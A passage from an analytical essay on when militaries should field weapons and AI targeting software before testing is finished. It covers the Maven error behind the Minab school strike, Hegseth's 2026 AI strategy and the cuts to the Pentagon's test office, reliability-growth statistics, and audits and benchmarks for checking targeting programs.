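The most likely explanation is therefore that haste exposed an old fault in the database. Software may have made the problem worse by letting staff process more targets than they could properly check, and by leading some of them to believe, wrongly, that Maven was checking too. An operational test could have revealed that misunderstanding if testers had put outdated records into an exercise and counted how many Central Command's staff caught while using Maven. None of the published accounts mentions such a test. On the public evidence, Maven was immature in this respect, whatever its strengths in planning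 strikes.

The same fault could affect other targets. American forces hit 13,000 targets in the first weeks of the war, according to a Pentagon figure reported in The Atlantic. If one in 1,000 of those targets was a civilian site with a faulty record, there were 13 such strikes. The true rate is unknown, and the Pentagon has not published a review of the other sites.

Palantir has since changed Maven so that it can re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. Some targeting experts also want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps. Either check might have flagged the school. But Maven can compare only the information it receives, so it would still miss a warning like the analyst's 2019 note if that warning were stored in a system not connected to Maven.

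## When officials choose to field before testing is finished

Officials who send a weapon to the front before testers have finished with it are betting that the delay would cost more lives than the faults a test would have found. They rarely write the bet down, but it fits on one line. Fielding now is the better choice if

B × T > p × H

B is the number of lives the system saves each month, and T is the length of the test in months. On the other side, p is the chance of a serious fault that the test would have caught, and H is the number of people the fault kills before anyone discovers it in use.

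In a hypothetical case, a device would save four lives a month and testing it would take six months, so waiting would mean 4 × 6 = 24 more deaths. The device has a one-in-five chance of a serious fault, which would kill 30 people before anyone found it. Skipping the test would therefore cause 0.2 × 30 = 6 deaths on average, so fielding now is clearly better.

With these numbers, a six-month wait would make sense only if a fault were at least 80 percent likely. A shorter test is easier to justify, because a six-week delay would lead to only about six deaths. A two-week trial would lead to about two, and if it caught half of the faults it would save three lives. The MRAP program did something similar, with limited blast tests first and long driving trials later.

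The calculation assumes that engineers can quickly fix any fault a test finds, and that B allows for the chance that the device does little good. But nobody knows B before the test, and the people who want the device usually supply the estimate. Even after MRAPs had been in use for years, the Pentagon had to cut its estimate of the lives they had saved.

### When waiting becomes the better choice

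The 30 deaths in the example could come from a fault that kills five soldiers a month and takes six months to find. If everything else stays the same, waiting still results in 24 deaths, but a different fault can reverse the decision.

| Fault | Deaths the official counts (H) | Average cost of skipping the test | Better choice on that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills 5 soldiers a month, found after 6 months | 30 | 6 | Field now |
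| Kills 5 soldiers a month, found after 30 months | 150 | 30 | Test first |
| Kills 10 soldiers and 190 civilians, and the official counts everyone | 200 | 40 | Test first |
| Kills 10 soldiers and 190 civilians, and the official counts only soldiers | 10 | 2 | Field now |

The fault in the second row is no more dangerous in any given month than the one in the first, but it stays hidden longer. This is a good argument for concurrent testing, since a six-month trial run while troops use the device should expose the fault by the end of the trial. Without a trial, the fault could stay hidden indefinitely.

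The last two rows describe the same fault and differ only in how the official accounts for it. Targeting software makes that accounting especially unreliable. If an army bombs a man whom the software wrongly marked as a militant, its records may list him as a militant killed, so a death that belongs in H looks like a success.

### An enemy who adapts

A long test does more harm when the enemy keeps finding ways to defeat the weapon. Suppose a new countermeasure appears every 12 weeks and makes a drone useless until its makers respond. If they take two weeks to update the drone, including testing, it works for ten weeks out of 12, or 83 percent of the time. If they take ten weeks, it works for only two, or 17 percent.

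If a four-week trial followed each two-week fix, the drone's useful time would fall from 83 to 50 percent, which few commanders would accept. A two-day trial would cut it only to 81 percent. A fast-adapting enemy therefore makes long tests a bad idea but hardly weakens the case for short ones.

Real countermeasures are rarely that complete. If the jamming only halved the drone's performance, a ten-week fix would still leave the drone with 58 percent of the usefulness it would have had if the enemy had never adapted. Some parts of a drone, such as the fuse, have little to do with jamming. About one in ten of the drones that Jajcay's team flew hit the target without exploding, and a thorough fuse test would stay valid after the Russians changed frequency. It makes sense to test such parts carefully once and to check new radio software in a day or two.

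### What makes officials override a test

Officials are more likely to skip or shorten testing when their own troops are visibly dying, the enemy adapts quickly, the equipment is cheap enough to lose, or politicians and senior commanders demand results. Deaths among the troops can be good evidence that B is large. A fast-adapting enemy makes test results outdated, and when a cheap drone fails, the failure often harms only its own mission. Political demand may decide whether officials field a weapon early, though it has no place in the calculation.

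Roadside bombs were plainly killing Americans in Iraq, yet the Marine Corps was slow to order mine-resistant trucks (MRAPs), so deaths alone did not make officials act quickly. The trucks were expensive, but their proven design kept the risk of failure low.

The bombs in Afghanistan created similar pressure, but Gorgon Stare, the wide-area camera, was neither cheap nor based on a mature design. The main argument for rushing it was that commanders wanted it, so the testers' objections deserved more weight than the same objections to a $500 drone would.

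All four pressures are strong in Ukraine. The case for fielding weapons quickly is clearest for interceptor drones, because they are cheap and a miss usually doesn't harm anyone who wasn't already in danger.

The October 7 attack created an intense demand for targets in Gaza. Software could produce each additional name with almost no effort, but the resulting strikes could kill whole families, so the ease of producing names was no reason to check the software less.

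There was much less reason to hurry before the Iran war, because the war had not yet killed any American troops and Iran could not adapt to strikes that had not happened. The pressure came from an order to attack more than 1,000 targets at once, including the school in Minab.

### Wartime rules before the war

The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, adopted wartime rules for AI seven weeks before the first strikes on Iran. Hegseth set them out in a strategy memo dated January 9, describing military AI as a race and telling officials to judge risks "as if we were at war" (Department of War, 2026).

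Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", without defining alignment. AI researchers use the word for how far a system does what people intend. If he meant it that way, he was accepting that some military AI would behave in ways its users did not want. But elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" to describe policies that agree with each other, so he may have meant only that offices should not wait until all their plans match.

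Hegseth's instructions require the department's AI office to report every month on how fast it is deploying systems in its priority projects, and to arrange for troops to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute.

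Three days later Hegseth defended the approach in a speech at SpaceX. Such barriers "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences," he said, according to *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the department's own account by Lopez. He has a point, since withholding a useful tool can get people killed. Armies also need time to learn new equipment, and they may not have that time once a war starts.

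Hegseth gave the same answer for systems that need different amounts of testing. One priority project gives commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff. Another develops AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps that lead to a strike. If a chatbot garbles a supply report, someone will probably notice and correct it, but an agent that helps choose targets could cause far more deaths before anyone noticed the mistake.

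Another weakness of the 30-day rule is that it applies to every release, however small the improvement. Troops waiting for a new model still have the old one, so B is only the improvement from one version to the next. The risk covers everything the new model does differently, including tasks the old one handled well. A big enough improvement could still justify the haste.

### What the board can and cannot waive

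Congress had imposed some limits a few weeks earlier. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy engineering officer, lists several duties in the defense act signed on December 18, 2025. The department had to set up a team by June 2026 to assess AI models and write testing procedures and performance standards. It also had to write a policy on threats such as tampering with a model. The board cannot cancel these duties, but as Courtney describes them, they require the department to write rules, not to test a particular model before troops use it.

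The law on operational testing of major weapons also still applies. But many AI tools are too small to count as major programs, so their testing depends largely on the department's own rules. A 2024 Pentagon manual requires government testers to use data independent of the contractor's training data, because a model could otherwise score well on examples it was trained on. The board could presumably waive this requirement because it comes from a manual.

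Courtney mainly objects that the board deals with delays one at a time. Permission to run new software on a military network, called an authorization to operate, routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. The 30-day target therefore cannot be met without constant waivers or a faster standard procedure. He recommends tiered certification and common standards of evidence, which would save time without giving up testing, since one service would not have to repeat another's tests from scratch.

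Mike Brown, a former head of the Pentagon's unit for buying commercial technology, was "very enthused" about the wider reforms, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute liked the idea of treating AI as a basic technology, like electricity, rather than as a separate program. But he wondered whether the military would need a separate effort to test an AI system's results before relying on them for decisions, which the strategy does not settle.

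In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung object that the strategy measures success by how fast the department adopts technology, not by how well the technology works. Both are researchers at the Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained foreign policy. They slightly overstate this criticism, because Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact" and tied future funding to them. But he did not ask for any measure of how often a system is wrong. They are right that the memo has no detailed guidance on obeying the laws of war, although it refers to "lawful" uses.

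Hegseth proposed replacing slow testing with a faster cycle of putting AI in users' hands, collecting their feedback within days and issuing updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Ukrainian drone makers work this way, but their feedback comes from crews who face Russian jamming every day. An army that is not fighting learns mainly whether its staff like a tool, which is poor evidence of how the tool would perform in a war.

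A delay for testing also causes fewer deaths in peacetime. The invented device saves four lives a month in wartime. If there is a 5 percent chance that war breaks out during its six-month test, and the war would start halfway through on average, waiting loses an expected 0.05 × 4 × 3 = 0.6 lives. If there is a 30 percent chance that the device is used in a war at some point, skipping the test loses an expected 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 lives, unless peacetime use exposes the fault first. Fielding early would make sense only if the chance of war during the test were above 15 percent.

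In January 2026 the chance of war with Iran may well have been higher than that. But the United States chose when to attack, so it could have planned time for testing.

The push for speed has continued. In late September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command and a project for "operationalizing the acquisition system", according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026).

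### The smaller test office

Hegseth had cut most of DOT&E's civilian posts before he issued the AI strategy. His May 2025 order also limited the office to 15 military staff and one senior leader, as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported. Twenty of the civilian posts were vacant before the cut, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

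Staffing later recovered unevenly. GAO found that the team covering space and strategic weapons fell from 14 posts to three, then recovered to nine by January 2026. The team for land warfare fell from 19 to four and recovered to only five.

Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support. As a result, staff lost access to a central store of test data for about two months, just as they were taking over their former colleagues' programs.

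He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and performed functions the law did not require. He put the savings at more than $300 million a year, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The point about duplication has some merit, because the services have capable testers of their own. For example, an Air Force wing, not DOT&E, recommended against fielding Gorgon Stare.

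A service that wants a weapon can overrule its own testers, and it has no duty to send Congress their conclusions. The public learned of the testers' findings on Gorgon Stare because a critic obtained a draft. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior defense officials said that cuts to Defense Department testing might speed up fielding but risked the loss of independent oversight.

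The cuts may not save much time, since a lack of funding held up many of the urgent wartime requests that GAO traced. They also save little money, about 0.02 percent of the Pentagon's $1.5 trillion budget request for 2027. Gorgon Stare cost more than $450 million, so preventing one bad purchase of that size would pay for more than a year of the spending that Hegseth cut.

Limiting the office to what the law requires could also leave programs on the fast-track purchasing routes without oversight, because no statute explicitly requires the office to oversee them. GAO has raised the question of whether one should. These programs are the easiest for a short-staffed office to drop, but they are also the most likely to give commanders immature weapons.

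Congress has pushed back on the cuts to the Pentagon's test office without reversing them. The defense act of December 2025 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. In a non-binding statement in January 2026, lawmakers praised the office's role in preventing "catastrophic failure", as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Lawmakers Boost Key Pentagon Test Office Slashed by Hegseth* (2026).

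By August little had changed. In a letter to Hegseth released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Democratic lawmakers put the reduction at about 74 percent of the staff and almost 80 percent of the budget. They said that as of May the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify it. They also asked how the Pentagon had accounted for cuts to the services' own testing. Those cuts would weaken the argument about duplication.

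The next chance for a reversal is the defense bill for 2027. The House version has a section on the office's deputy directors, senior posts that the reorganization abolished, according to the contents list on the legislative site Bill Sponsor. The House passed the bill in July by four votes, but it stalled in the Senate. It will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress finishes it first, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Democrats will control both chambers from that day. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has said oversight of the department will be his party's top priority on the committee.

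### Whether a country fighting for survival owes the same justification

Ukraine is fighting an invasion, which gives it a much better reason for haste than the Pentagon had in January 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* puts its title question to experts, but the outlet is Ukrainian and not neutral.

"When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible," Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told a reporter. He expects that international law will always clash with that impulse to some extent. This prediction is probably right, but it does not show that a threatened country is entitled to use any means.

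The danger of defeat can make B enormous, since losing the war might expose millions of people to occupation. But it does not make a fault less likely, and it gives no reason to leave anyone out of H. The laws of war bind a country defending itself just as they bind the invader.

National survival is also a weaker excuse for fielding an untested weapon when the risk falls on civilians who gain nothing from it. Ukraine has a practical reason to consider the risk to civilians, since many of its strike drones fly over Ukrainian villages. Israel and the United States had less practical reason to do so in Gaza and Iran, where the people at risk were foreigners.

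The drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that ten AI-controlled drones with no link to an operator had attacked near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years earlier. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Operators who inspected the area afterward reportedly found that the drones had hit a truck and a couple of Russian soldiers. His account is the only evidence for the attack. If it is true, the drones would have been just as dangerous to a Ukrainian soldier or a farmer in the area.

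Ukraine's defense ministry now forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target. Hoskins calls such checks "nonsensical" because operators are under pressure to defer to the AI's speed and authority. If he is right, a human check cannot make up for weak testing, and armies need to know more about how the software behaves before they use it.

Governments in much less danger than Ukraine's also call their wars existential, so that claim alone isn't enough to decide how much testing a country should do before fielding a weapon. It is more useful to ask how much testing the country could manage. Ukraine can't spend six months testing every drone, but it can run short trials like the one its defense ministry held for guided drones in September 2026, in the fifth year of the invasion.

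## Which faults field use finds and which it misses

A short trial finds only some of a weapon's faults, so an army that fields the weapon early relies on combat to reveal the rest. Combat quickly reveals faults that are common and obvious. Rare faults can take years to appear, and even a common fault can stay hidden if nobody can tell when the weapon has made a mistake.

### Test, fix and repeat

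Reliability growth is the improvement that comes from finding and fixing faults. The Pentagon's traditional method is to run a system until it fails, work out why, change the design and run it again. The second run shows whether the change fixed the fault without introducing a new one, according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study the Pentagon requested.

Early repairs help most, because frequent faults appear first. Suppose a drone has three faults, which ruin one flight in 5, one in 50 and one in 5,000. Together they ruin about 22 percent of flights. Fixing the first cuts that to 2 percent, and also fixing the second cuts it to 0.02 percent. A crew has almost a 90 percent chance of seeing the first fault within ten flights. It needs about 100 flights for a similar chance of seeing the second, and about 10,000 for the third.

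In 1964 an engineer named Duane, who was tracking tests of aircraft accessories, noticed that the number of failures and the hours of testing fell close to a straight line when he plotted both on logarithmic scales. The Army later popularized a formula based on that pattern, the Crow-AMSAA model:

expected failures by time t = λt^β

Here λ sets the scale and β describes the trend. Failures become rarer over time if β is below 1, stay equally frequent if it equals 1, and become more frequent if it is above 1.

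The failure rate at any moment is the slope of that curve, λβt^(β−1). The mean time between failures is the inverse of the rate, so it grows in proportion to t^(1−β). With a β of 0.6, ten times as much use multiplies the time between failures by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. The table uses that β and a λ of 1.

| Hours of use | Expected failures so far | Mean time between failures at that point |
|---|---|---|
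| 100 | 16 | 10.5 hours |
| 1,000 | 63 | 26 hours |
| 10,000 | 251 | 66 hours |

At this rate, doubling the time between failures takes nearly six times as much use. A large fleet builds up hours quickly, since 1,000 trucks driven for ten hours each supply 10,000 hours. But a defense reliability manual on the website of the Safety and Reliability Society defines growth as "deliberate improvement" through methodical changes, so the hours help only if someone uses them to make repairs. Angel Fire, for example, spent more than 18 months in Iraq without gaining a usable night camera.

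### What the growth curve assumes

The National Research Council panel accepted growth models for planning a test program, and for tracking progress if engineers check the assumptions. It did not support using them to forecast reliability without a comprehensive validation. It expected that validation would regularly show the models failing beyond the very near future.

One assumption is that nothing changes between tests except the repairs. The panel imagined a system that engineers test in the cold, repair, and then test in the heat. It may fail more often the second time even though it has fewer faults. The same problem arises with Ukrainian drones whenever Russia changes its jamming. A firmware team could fix every fault it found in April and still see losses rise in June. Losses could also fall because a Russian jamming unit had moved away, and the team might credit its own fixes.

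The curve also rises smoothly, whereas real reliability jumps when engineers install a repair and stays flat in between. The panel added that hours of testing often predict reliability poorly, partly because an hour in a laboratory is gentler than an hour in the field. Planners try to allow for the difference. In one Pentagon planning curve in the study, they aim for 90 hours between failures in developmental testing but expect only 81 in the operational test, where new kinds of failure may appear.

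Weapons have often remained unreliable after long rounds of testing and repair. DOT&E reported to Congress on 52 major systems between 2006 and 2011. Half missed their reliability thresholds, but all 52 went into full production, according to the National Research Council. The council's panel traced the reliability failures mainly to shortfalls in the earliest stages of developmental testing, and it preferred a reliable initial design to extensive repairs later. These findings suggest that it may be hard to field a rough prototype and repair it into a dependable weapon. They also reflect poorly on the peacetime process, which approved the purchase of every system that missed its threshold.

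Part of the explanation is that a commercial manufacturer loses sales and pays warranty costs when its product is unreliable, whereas the government and the troops carry most of the risk of an unreliable weapon. Ukrainian units that choose their own drones shift some of that risk back to the makers.

### Common faults and rare ones

If a fault affects a share p of flights, the chance of seeing it at least once in n flights is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A fault that affects 30 percent of flights has a 97 percent chance of appearing within ten flights. Jajcay's FPV team in the Donbas lost 31 percent of its flights to Russian jamming, so crews on that sector did not need a formal trial to discover the problem.

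A unit that flies 500 drones a week has a 9.5 percent chance each week of seeing a fault that occurs on average once in 5,000 flights. It would need about 15,000 flights, or 30 weeks, for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once, and by then it would probably be flying a different version of the drone.

An entire army gathers evidence much faster. Ukraine was using more than 200,000 FPV drones a month in 2025. If each contained a part that failed once in 5,000 flights, that part would fail about 40 times a month, often enough for an engineer to investigate. But 40 different crews might each see one failure and blame jamming. More than half of the flights by Jajcay's team failed anyway, so one more lost drone would hardly stand out. Engineers could find the pattern only if the crews' reports reached one place and included the model of each part.

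Rare faults matter most when they are deadly. The growth curve counts a drone that misses a truck and a drone that explodes beside its own crew as one failure each. An army can still use drones that miss half the time, but if one launch in 5,000 killed a crew member, 200,000 launches a month would cause 40 deaths a month.

### How many clean trials it takes

A unit that has never seen a fault may not have flown enough to see one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5 percent when p is roughly 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

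A tester needs about 3,000 launches without an early explosion to show that a drone explodes too early in fewer than one launch in 1,000. If one drone does explode early, the number rises to about 4,700, because the tester now has to show that the failure was bad luck. A week of 500 launches with no early explosions shows only that the rate is below one in 167.

Very rare failures require an impractical amount of testing. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same rule, a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it was at least as safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) takes the 275 million figure from the research organization RAND.

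They also calculated how far other evidence could shorten the road test. If design checks and simulations had already made engineers 90 percent confident that the car was 100 times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles would be enough. If the engineers were only 10 percent confident, they would need 476 million miles. That is more than RAND's figure because the method assumes the worst about anything the engineers cannot rule out.

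An immature weapon is closer to the second case. The army skipped the trials that would have given it confidence in the weapon beforehand, so it needs more evidence from the field than an army that ran them.

The failure-free trials must also expose the system to the danger in question. If a truck completes 3,000 missions without meeting a bomb, those missions provide no evidence of how well its hull withstands a blast. MRAPs reached the Army in Iraq during a lull in the fighting, which is one reason the controlled explosions in their test program were so valuable. Engineers could learn how the hull behaved without waiting for an attack.

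### When every week brings a new version

Evidence from field use applies only to the version that people used. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a claim about reliability only if the testers used the version of the software that the claim is about.

If a unit flew 500 drones a week for a year without an early explosion, and the software never changed, those 26,000 flights would show that the rate of early explosions was below about one in 8,700. If a new version arrived every week and the unit did not count flights on earlier versions, it could only show that the rate was below about one in 167.

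Throwing away all the evidence gathered before an update is too strict, because most updates leave most of a drone unchanged. Deciding how much of the old evidence to keep is harder. In another calculation, Zhao and colleagues considered a car whose first version had driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to show that it was as safe as a human driver. The company then replaced it with a second version.

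| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | None |
| 99 percent | About 19 million |
| 80 percent | About 170 million |

Even a 1 percent doubt that the second version is no worse than the first requires 19 million miles. With a 20 percent doubt, the second version needs more than twice as many miles as the first did. The first version started with strong engineering evidence, whereas the case for the second rests on a belief that it is probably no worse.

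Past evidence also counts for less when the conditions change and the system doesn't. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) examined a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving, with assessors 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure counted for about 120 summer ones. They left software updates for future work, but if an update reduced the weight of earlier evidence by the same proportion, 500 failure-free drone flights before the update would count for about 60.

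Conditions in war are less favorable than in their example. The assessors had weather and traffic data to support their belief that the new conditions were no worse. A drone crew has good reason to expect worse conditions, because the Russians are trying to create them. Evidence about how a radio performed under last month's jamming may therefore deserve no credit.

Evidence about a drone's fuse can stay valid longer if engineers keep the fuse separate from the radio software. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar idea for cars, in which a simple backup system that can stop the vehicle might keep the overall failure rate steady while the main software changes. They call this only a first approximation, because an update can change the kinds of mistake the backup has to catch. In a drone, engineers would have to check that new radio software could not send a false signal to the fuse.

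### Errors that nobody recognizes

The calculations so far assume that people recognize failures when they happen. Suppose a targeting program misidentifies 10 percent of the people it marks, and the army recognizes one mistake in every hundred. Out of 1,000 strikes, 100 hit the wrong person and the army records one of them. The program then appears to have an error rate of 0.1 percent.

More use would not correct that figure. After 10,000 strikes the army would have recorded ten mistakes, still 0.1 percent, and would be more confident in the wrong figure. If it then halved the staff who investigate complaints, and they recognized half as many mistakes, the recorded error rate would fall by half, and a growth curve would show the program becoming more accurate.

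Drone records have a milder form of the problem. When a drone loses its link, the recording stops at the moment an engineer most wants to see. Suppose 100 drones take off and 40 lose their link before reaching a target. Six of the other 60 fail because of bad fuses. An engineer who studies only the complete recordings will conclude that fuses are the main problem. The crews can correct that conclusion because they know how many drones they lost, but they may not know why the links failed.

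A wrong strike that the army counts as a success is worse than a missing record, because if engineers use strike records to improve the software, they will train it to repeat the mistake.

Records also need to separate different kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that either lets a self-driving car continue or makes it intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. A log that records failures without saying which kind can lead even cautious analysts to "dangerously optimistic" conclusions. In one example, the monitor had failed once, and an analyst who ignored the type of failure estimated that it needed only about a thousandth of the further failure-free operation it actually needed.

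A targeting program makes the same two kinds of error, since it can mark a civilian or overlook a militant. An army is more likely to notice the militant it overlooked, because he may attack its soldiers. Imagine that the software makes 100 errors of each kind, and the army notices 20 overlooked militants and one wrongly marked civilian. The engineers would probably lower the cut-off score to catch more militants, which would put more civilians on the list. Revising the software after combat could therefore make it more dangerous to civilians while the army's records showed fewer errors.

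Salako and Muhammad say a good log would record the software version, the data the software received, the conditions and the decision. Someone then works out the correct answer independently of the software's own score. This is difficult when the decision changes what happens next, because a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that it needed to brake. Similarly, a street that stays quiet after an air strike does not show that the dead man was a threat. The investigator has to reconstruct what was known before the decision, so the army must keep the intelligence it used.

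### A drone, a truck and a targeting program

These limits affect weapons very differently.

| | FPV drone under jamming | Armored truck | Target recommendation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Jamming can down 3 flights in 10, so crews discover it almost at once | Breakdowns appear during long drives; rollovers are rarer | A 10 percent error is common, but one outdated record among 1,000 sites is easy to miss |
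| Proof | About 100 flights can estimate a 40 percent hit rate to within 10 points | Few trucks meet a bomb, so testers must set off their own | 3,000 checked targets without an error would show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
| Change | New jamming can make results useless within months | Hull results last for years, but Iraqi roads are a poor guide to Afghan ones | A lower cut-off or a mass evacuation can change accuracy in a day |
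| Visibility | The pilot sees static at once but may misjudge its cause | The crew knows that the truck has rolled over or broken down | The army may never learn that it hit the wrong person |

The drone's main difficulty is that conditions keep changing, which is a good reason to revise it quickly. A maker that waited for 3,000 flights without a failure before every radio update would always be behind the Russians. The truck changes slowly and its failures are easy to see, so the Army could learn a lot from using it, but not how well its hull would withstand a type of bomb that had never hit it.

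Field use is least effective at improving the targeting program. The program can make frequent errors that go unnoticed, and strikes do not become easier to judge as their number grows. Checking the program takes deliberate work by people who assess targets without relying on it.

### Tests that take hours or days

Some tests, such as automated regression tests, are fast enough to use in wartime. They rerun a stored set of cases whenever the software changes and flag any case that the old version handled better. A maker of terminal guidance could use combat video of vehicles, including those that turned or drove behind trees. At ten seconds per case, 3,000 cases take a little over eight hours, so the team can start the test in the evening and have the results by morning.

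These tests work well for catching updates that break something, but they can't show how a drone will perform against a jammer that nobody has recorded. If developers keep adjusting the software until it passes, it will also end up fitting the stored cases better than conditions at the front.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way around that second problem for AI agents that change their own instructions and tools. The developers freeze the new version, then collect fresh cases to compare it with a stable earlier one. The new version must be meaningfully better at something they chose in advance and no worse, within a set margin, at every ability they want to protect. For a guided drone, one such ability could be telling a civilian car from a military truck.

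A comparison like this needs more trials than a demonstration does. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in hit rate from 80 to 70 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, testers need about 230 trials of each version. Ukraine's defense ministry gave each team up to three attempts in its September 2026 trial of guided drones. Recorded video can supply hundreds of cases in an hour, so the team can save its live flights for what video cannot test, such as wind and failing motors.

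Checking human reviewers against planted names can be just as quick. Testers could secretly add 60 known civilians to a copy of a target list, since a name planted in the live system could lead to a real strike. If the reviewers rejected all 60, the 3/n rule would put their miss rate below about 5 percent. At half an hour per name, reviewing the planted names would take 30 hours, or one long day for three analysts. The reviewers must also see the other names on the list, because otherwise they could pass by rejecting everyone.

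Staged release means giving an update to a few users first. Suppose 20 drone units each fly ten missions with new software that ruins 30 percent of flights. Together they lose 60. If one unit had tried the update first while the others waited, it would have lost about three. Software engineers call the first group a canary. A canary limits the damage from a common fault but is too small to find a rare one. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* warns that a canary "cannot repair an invalid statistical comparison", so a team should not use a small release to excuse a poor test.

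Staged release is a bad way to test targeting software, because its early mistakes would harm people in wrongly targeted houses. An army could instead run the new version in shadow mode, a technique Salako and Muhammad mention for cars, in which the software makes recommendations that nobody acts on. Analysts would choose targets as usual, and a separate team would investigate cases where they and the software disagreed. The team should also check some cases where they agreed, since both may have relied on the same bad intelligence.

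### Auditing a random sample of strikes

Audits come closest to solving the visibility problem. An independent team picks strikes at random and investigates each one fully, whether or not anyone has complained. Israeli forces struck about 320 targets a day in the first ten weeks of the Gaza war, or about 2,200 a week. If 10 percent of those strikes had hit the wrong target, a random sample of 50 would contain about five such errors, with only a 0.5 percent chance of containing none.

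Auditing 50 cases at ten hours each takes 500 hours, or a week's work for about 13 people. Ten weeks of such audits would cover 500 strikes, enough to estimate a 10 percent error rate to within about 2.6 percentage points. The reported check of several hundred names marked by Lavender was a similar sample, but the army would have had to repeat it whenever officers changed the cut-off.

The auditors also need evidence of their own, which in Gaza could mean hospital records and interviews with neighbors, both hard to get during the fighting. They would be unable to resolve some cases and should report those as unresolved. If five of the 50 strikes were clearly wrong and another ten were uncertain, the error rate in the sample would be between 10 and 30 percent. Even the lower figure is a hundred times the 0.1 percent in the earlier example.

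Random samples often miss rare mistakes. If one target in 1,000 was a school with an outdated military label, like the one in Minab, a sample of 50 targets would have only a 5 percent chance of including one. An army would do better to look for such mistakes deliberately, starting with the sites that have the oldest records.

An audit after a strike comes too late to protect the people it hit. Investigating a random sample of approved targets beforehand could find mistakes in time to call off the strike. It would delay only strikes on the sampled targets, and a high error rate would give commanders a reason to stop and check the rest.

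### Continuous testing of military AI

American policy proposals have concentrated on another tool, the benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring and comparing AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo written after Hegseth became defense secretary, says the Pentagon lacks standardized, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI. The Pentagon began a pilot with the company Scale AI in February 2024, but the memo calls such efforts too narrow and too dependent on vendors.

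The memo proposes testing models before the Pentagon awards a contract, including deliberate attempts to make them fail, and again after troops start using them. The later tests would check for model drift, a decline in performance that can occur when real conditions move away from a model's training data. The Pentagon would keep all results in a central store, which it lacked for its urgent purchases in Iraq and Afghanistan. The memo asks for $10 million on top of an existing $10 million budget, a small sum next to the $1.3 billion contract for Maven.

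The people who write a benchmark know the right answers, but there may be nobody who knows the right answer about a real target. The memo does not resolve this weakness. A repeated benchmark could show that Maven still recognizes a tank in a photograph, but it would catch a mistake like the one at Minab only if the test cases included outdated records.

The memo also recommends that the Pentagon test people and software together. It cites Air Combat Evolution, a program in which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, developed software to fly combat aircraft. Test pilots often overrode the software too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. The officers who approved Lavender's targets, by contrast, reportedly trusted the software too much. Tests of human reviewers should therefore count the good recommendations they reject as well as the bad ones they approve.

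The Federation of American Scientists memo says there is no consensus on how often to retest a model in use and recommends that the Pentagon study the question. A fixed schedule would suit targeting software badly because conditions can change overnight. Retesting after any change that could affect accuracy, such as a new version, data source or cut-off score, would make more sense. The October 2023 order to evacuate northern Gaza would have been such a change.

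This kind of retesting need not conflict with Hegseth's order to give troops new commercial models within 30 days of their release. If experts need half an hour to judge each answer, 300 fresh cases take 150 hours, about a week's work for four people.
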